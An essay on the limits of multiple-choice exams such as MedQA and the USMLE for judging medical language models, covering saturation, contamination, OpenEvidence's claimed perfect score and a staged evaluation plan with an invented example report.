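Researchers have used the same MedQA test questions since 2020, and the best score has risen from 36.7% to 96.9%. Newer medical tests have shorter records. With MedQA, a team can quickly check whether its new small model matches, say, the leading model of 2023.

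The record is less useful for the best current models, because MedQA is saturated. A fixed test also loses relevance as populations change and new drugs arrive, an objection that Alaa and colleagues mention. A model that follows current guidelines may lose points if the answer key follows outdated ones.

Regular releases of new questions would help. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest first showing several models only the answer choices and having clinicians rewrite any question the models can reconstruct. But scores on new questions can't be compared with old scores unless researchers run both sets on the same models for a while.

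Comparing scores over time also requires knowing which version of a model produced each one. A score labeled only "GPT" or "Gemini" is of little use a year later, because companies update the models they host without notice. Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore recorded the exact model identifier and the time of every request.

### Does a knowledgeable model have to score well?

Jin's comparison with medical students appeals to common sense. A doctor who doesn't know medicine can't practise it well, so a model that fails a test of medical knowledge can't be any good either. Written out, the argument needs three steps:

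1. A model that is competent at clinical work has medical knowledge.
2. A model that has medical knowledge scores well on the test.
3. So a model that scores badly isn't competent at clinical work.

Defenders of accuracy as a baseline usually state only the first step of their argument. The second step, that a low score shows a lack of medical knowledge, is weaker. Qwen3.5 9B scored 2.4% on a Polish exam under one instruction and 78.5% under another, though its medical knowledge was the same. Some small models score higher without the answer choices than with them. This happened in Cocchieri and colleagues' experiment too, which counts against their view that the multiple-choice format is a necessary basis for evaluation. A model may also have the medical knowledge but fail because it is weak in the exam's language.

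Testing accuracy first has exceptions too. A tool such as OpenEvidence searches the medical literature before it answers, so its knowledge may come from the literature rather than the model. A hospital that tests only the underlying model could therefore reject a system that works well. A model that turns a doctor's dictation into a letter may need less medical knowledge than a licensing exam covers.

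When a person fails a multiple-choice medical test, it is fairly safe to conclude that they don't know enough medicine. Nearly every candidate who knows the material can pick a letter and fill in the form, and one who has a bad day can resit. Before drawing the same conclusion about a model, evaluators have to read a sample of its wrong answers, try a second prompt, and make sure that the scoring program found an answer in each reply, which takes an hour or two. If the model still fails, the most likely explanation is that it doesn't know enough medicine.

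### Accuracy as a screening test

Doctors have well-developed standards for cheap tests that come before expensive ones. A screening test for cancer must miss very few people who have the disease and spare many of the others a biopsy, but it doesn't have to be right about everyone.

In an invented example, a hospital group is considering 40 models, 10 of which a full evaluation would find suitable. All 10 pass a multiple-choice medical test, and so do 15 of the 30 unsuitable models. The 15 models that fail are all unsuitable, so a failing score rules a model out. But only 10 of the 25 models that pass, or 40%, are suitable.

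Screening by accuracy is still useful. Suppose the group can evaluate only five models. If it picks them at random from all 40, it has a 78% chance of including at least one suitable model. Picking them at random from the 25 that passed raises the chance to 94%. Testing all 40 for accuracy would cost about $200 at the average price that Nananukul and Kejriwal paid.

The result depends heavily on the numbers, as three variations show.

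| Version of the example | Models that pass | Suitable among them | Models that fail | Suitable among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 | 10 (40%) | 15 | 0 |
| Saturated test | 38 | 10 (26%) | 2 | 0 |
| One suitable model fails | 24 | 9 (38%) | 16 | 1 (6%) |
| Higher pass mark, scores unrelated to suitability among those that passed | 10 | 4 (40%) | 30 | 6 (20%) |

Passing a saturated test barely changes the chance that a model is suitable, which rises from 25% to 26%. Five models picked at random from those that pass include a suitable one 80% of the time, only slightly more often than with no test. Jin's 60% mark now works like this for most models, since even the weakest model in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study cleared it.

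If one suitable model fails the test, perhaps because of a formatting fault, then failing doesn't show that a model is unsuitable. The group may not mind losing that model, since it has nine others, unless it was the only one small enough to run on the group's own computers.

Raising the pass mark on a saturated test helps only if models with higher scores are also more likely to be suitable. Among the leading models, exam rankings are a poor guide to clinical rankings, so a higher mark removes suitable and unsuitable models in equal proportion. The group loses six suitable models, and the proportion of suitable models on its shorter list is no higher than before.

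Accuracy is useful for screening out weak models but not for choosing among strong ones. A developer with a new small medical model should run MedQA first. A hospital choosing among the three or four leading commercial models can skip it and start by testing them on its own cases.

### What the habit costs

A test that is easy to run can still do harm if it replaces better ones. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) counted 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025.

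| Kind of study | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenarios | 1,857 | 40% |
| Exam-style tasks | 1,704 | 37% |
| Real patient data | 1,048 | 23% |
| Prospective randomised trials (included in the row above) | 19 | 0.4% |

The 1,704 exam-style studies outnumber randomised trials by about 90 to one. This ratio can't show that exam studies displaced trials, so it is weaker evidence than it looks for Raji's view that exams distract researchers. Someone with a laptop can run an exam study in a week, while a trial needs a hospital, ethical approval and hundreds of patients. Without exams, most of those studies would probably not have become trials.

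A better criticism is that many of these inexpensive studies were too small to measure even accuracy precisely. At least a quarter of all the studies had samples smaller than 30. A score of 80% on 30 questions has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and running a few hundred more questions would have cost almost nothing.

Medical evaluation of language models may be shifting from testing knowledge towards testing clinical practice. Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) describe this shift in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, a review of 39 medical test sets.

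Multiple-choice tests are also easy to run, so a developer can try every version of a model on MedQA and release the one that scores highest. Choosing this way always biases the reported score upward, even if nobody cheats. Suppose 20 versions are equally good, with a true accuracy of 90%, and their scores vary independently. The best of the 20 would score about 1.6 points too high by luck alone. The real effect is smaller because versions of one model make many of the same mistakes.

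### A perfect score on the licensing exam

In July 2023, OpenEvidence, the company behind a search tool for doctors, announced the first AI to score above 90% on the USMLE (OpenEvidence, 2023). It added that single-point differences on the exam translate into highly impactful differences in performance. The company had used the official 2022 sample exam, according to *OpenEvidence's gen AI bests ChatGPT, Med-PaLM 2 on US medical licensing exam* (Roger, 2023). A sample exam of about 325 text questions has a margin of error of more than three points for scores near 90%, so the claim about single-point differences was wrong.

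In August 2025, OpenEvidence (2025) announced that its system was the first in history to score "a perfect 100%" on the USMLE. The announcement links to the system's explanation of each answer but does not give the number of questions.

No outside company can give its model the actual USMLE. *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment* (Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) explains that the exam material is secure and that earlier claims of AI passing relied on sample questions or on lookalikes from test-preparation sites. The lead author works at the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the exam. The public sample used in the paper had 377 questions, 325 of them without images, while the three real steps have about 1,100 in total. The sample leaves out Step 3's simulated cases, and its Step 3 questions are noticeably easier than the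 real ones. The exam's scores and pass marks also aren't percentages of correct answers.

OpenEvidence most likely used the text questions in such a sample. Trust AI's *Isaac OneHealth Achieves Perfect 100% on Medical Licensing Examination* (2025) claims the same result for a dental product on "the same 324-question benchmark". Dendritic Health advertises 100% on 325 questions. It adjusted its own models for multiple-choice questions but ran its rivals' models on default settings.

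A perfect score on 324 questions is impressive, and chance doesn't explain it. The 95% interval runs from 98.9% to 100%. OpenEvidence's founder, Daniel Nadler, said that GPT-5 scored 97% in the company's own evaluation, which would be about ten wrong answers. If OpenEvidence's system got all ten of those right, a split that lopsided in either direction would happen by chance about once in 500 tries. But the 2022 sample questions had been online with their answers for three years. We can't tell from the score whether the system reasoned better than GPT-5 or had seen the questions during training or development.

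In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model*, Nadler agreed that the exam isn't the best way to evaluate the tool in a clinical context, and presented the result as help for medical students. The company's $210 million funding round had closed the month before, so the score didn't bring in that money. Still, other firms were competing on exam scores. Pathway Medical had advertised 96% and a first place earlier that year, before the doctors' network Doximity bought it for $63 million.

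In June 2026, the *Nature Medicine* comparison placed OpenEvidence below three general models on MedQA and HealthBench. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that the company demanded a retraction. Nadler cited an "obvious data contamination issue", and the company also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, which the researchers reject. A peer reviewer had also raised contamination, so that objection has merit, but it applies at least as much to a perfect score on a public sample exam. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski asks whether anyone would have dismissed the exam as unrepresentative if OpenEvidence had done badly on it.

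Physicians in the same study also rated OpenEvidence's answers lower, and contamination can't explain that because the queries came from routine care. A later preprint found the opposite, but OpenEvidence helped design and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians who rated the answers. More important, Spichak's interviewees agree that nobody has good evidence that either kind of system improves patients' health.

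### A workable order

Accuracy is a reasonable first step only if other steps follow it and each one can stop the model from advancing. The table adds detail to the sequence of evidence that McKinney and colleagues describe. The hospital or developer should set every limit before seeing the results.

| Stage | What the evaluators do | What stops the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exam questions | Measure accuracy and its interval on a fixed version of the model, including some questions newer than its training data | The whole interval is below the pass mark, and the wrong answers reveal no formatting fault |
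| 2. The same questions, changed | Withhold the choices, add "none of the above", record confidence, swap details that shouldn't matter | Too many confident errors or unexplained changes of answer |
| 3. Written answers | Have clinicians mark replies to real queries from the intended users | Seriously harmful advice above the limit |
| 4. Past cases | Run the model on consecutive records from the place that will use it | Worse decisions than the hospital can accept, or a clear gap between groups of patients |
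| 5. Silent use | Run the model during live visits without showing anyone its output | Unsafe advice above the limit, too many false alarms, or answers that arrive too late |
| 6. Randomised comparison | Compare care with and without the model | Harm to patients, or too little benefit to justify the cost |

The first two stages take days and cost little. Stage 3 is the first to need more than a few clinicians. McKinney and colleagues recommend a structured marking scheme, which lets evaluators measure how well the markers agree. A model can mark most of the answers if clinicians mark a sample and the evaluators check whether the model disagrees with the clinicians more than the clinicians disagree with each other.

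Stage 4 should use consecutive records because hand-picked cases tend to be textbook ones. The model should also be given only what the doctor knew at the time. If a record already mentions antibiotics, the model may identify sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from the prescription alone.

Silent use must cover many cases to show that unsafe advice is rare. If reviewers find no unsafe advice in n cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Penda's staff found none in 100 audited cases, so unsafe advice could still occur in up to about 3% of visits. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases with no unsafe advice.

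But silent use can't show what clinicians will do with the advice, so testing that requires a comparison in which they see the output. Kucharski describes a study of almost 1,500 visits to Kenyan clinics in which 99% of the model's recommendations agreed with local guidelines. Clinicians ignored just over 60% of its suggested edits to their notes, and when they acted, they were more likely to adopt harmful recommendations than beneficial ones.

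For that last stage, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, recommend preregistered trials in several centres, under ordinary working conditions, with shared outcome measures that put safety first. Outcomes such as errors in the record are easier to trace to the model than outcomes such as deaths, which matter more but have many other causes. It makes sense to measure both and to state beforehand which is the primary outcome.

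Some uses don't need all six stages. A tool that drafts appointment letters for a secretary to check could stop after the fourth. If the company changes the model, the hospital should repeat at least the first two stages. Exam accuracy is most useful there because it is easy to measure, and a sudden drop of five points is a warning that something has gone wrong.

### What a report should contain

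Readers can judge a score only if the researchers describe how they got it. TRIPOD-LLM, a 2025 reporting guideline, provides a checklist for different kinds of language-model study. McKinney and colleagues say it emphasises transparency and results for each task, and that researchers can also use such checklists while planning a study. Many journals now require a checklist. A checklist would have obliged OpenEvidence to state which questions its system answered, although it can't make a test relevant.

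A model's accuracy score depends on how indeterminate replies are counted. An early study of ChatGPT left them out and reported 55.1% accuracy on Step 1. Yaneva and colleagues point out that counting them as wrong, as the real exam would, lowers the figure to 36.1%.

Here is a filled-in report for an invented model, Marlow 12B, after the first four stages. A press release would probably include only the MedQA accuracy.

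| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Version | Marlow 12B, fixed on 3 November 2026, running on the clinics' own computers |
| Intended use | Suggests diagnoses to clinicians in urgent-care clinics; not for patients |
| Set-up | MedQA, 1,273 questions with four choices, one run, reasoning allowed, prompt published |
| Accuracy | 1,146 correct, 90.0% (95% interval 88.3% to 91.6%); pass mark set at 80% |
| Unusable replies | 9 after one retry, counted as wrong |
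| Questions newer than the training data | 176 of 200 correct, 88.0% (82.8% to 91.8%) |
| Without choices | 890 of 1,259 correct, 70.7%; clinicians agreed with 94 of 100 verdicts by the model judge |
| "None of the above" added to 400 questions | Chosen in 58 of the 100 where it was right and 12 of the 300 where it was wrong |
| Confidence | 960 answers at 90% or more, 41 of them wrong (4.3%) |
| Patient's sex swapped in 900 questions | 55 answers changed, compared with 52 after harmless rewording |
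| Written answers | 200 queries from clinic staff, each marked by two physicians; 1 seriously harmful reply |
| Past cases | Right leading diagnosis in 216 of 300 consecutive visits, 72.0% (66.7% to 76.8%) |
| Seriously harmful advice in past cases | 3 of 300, 1.0% (0.2% to 2.9%); limit set at 2% |
| Silent use | Not yet done |
| Randomised comparison | Not yet done |
| Decision | Begin silent use in two clinics, because the rate of harmful advice could still be above the limit; no clinician sees the output until at least 1,000 more cases show that it isn't |
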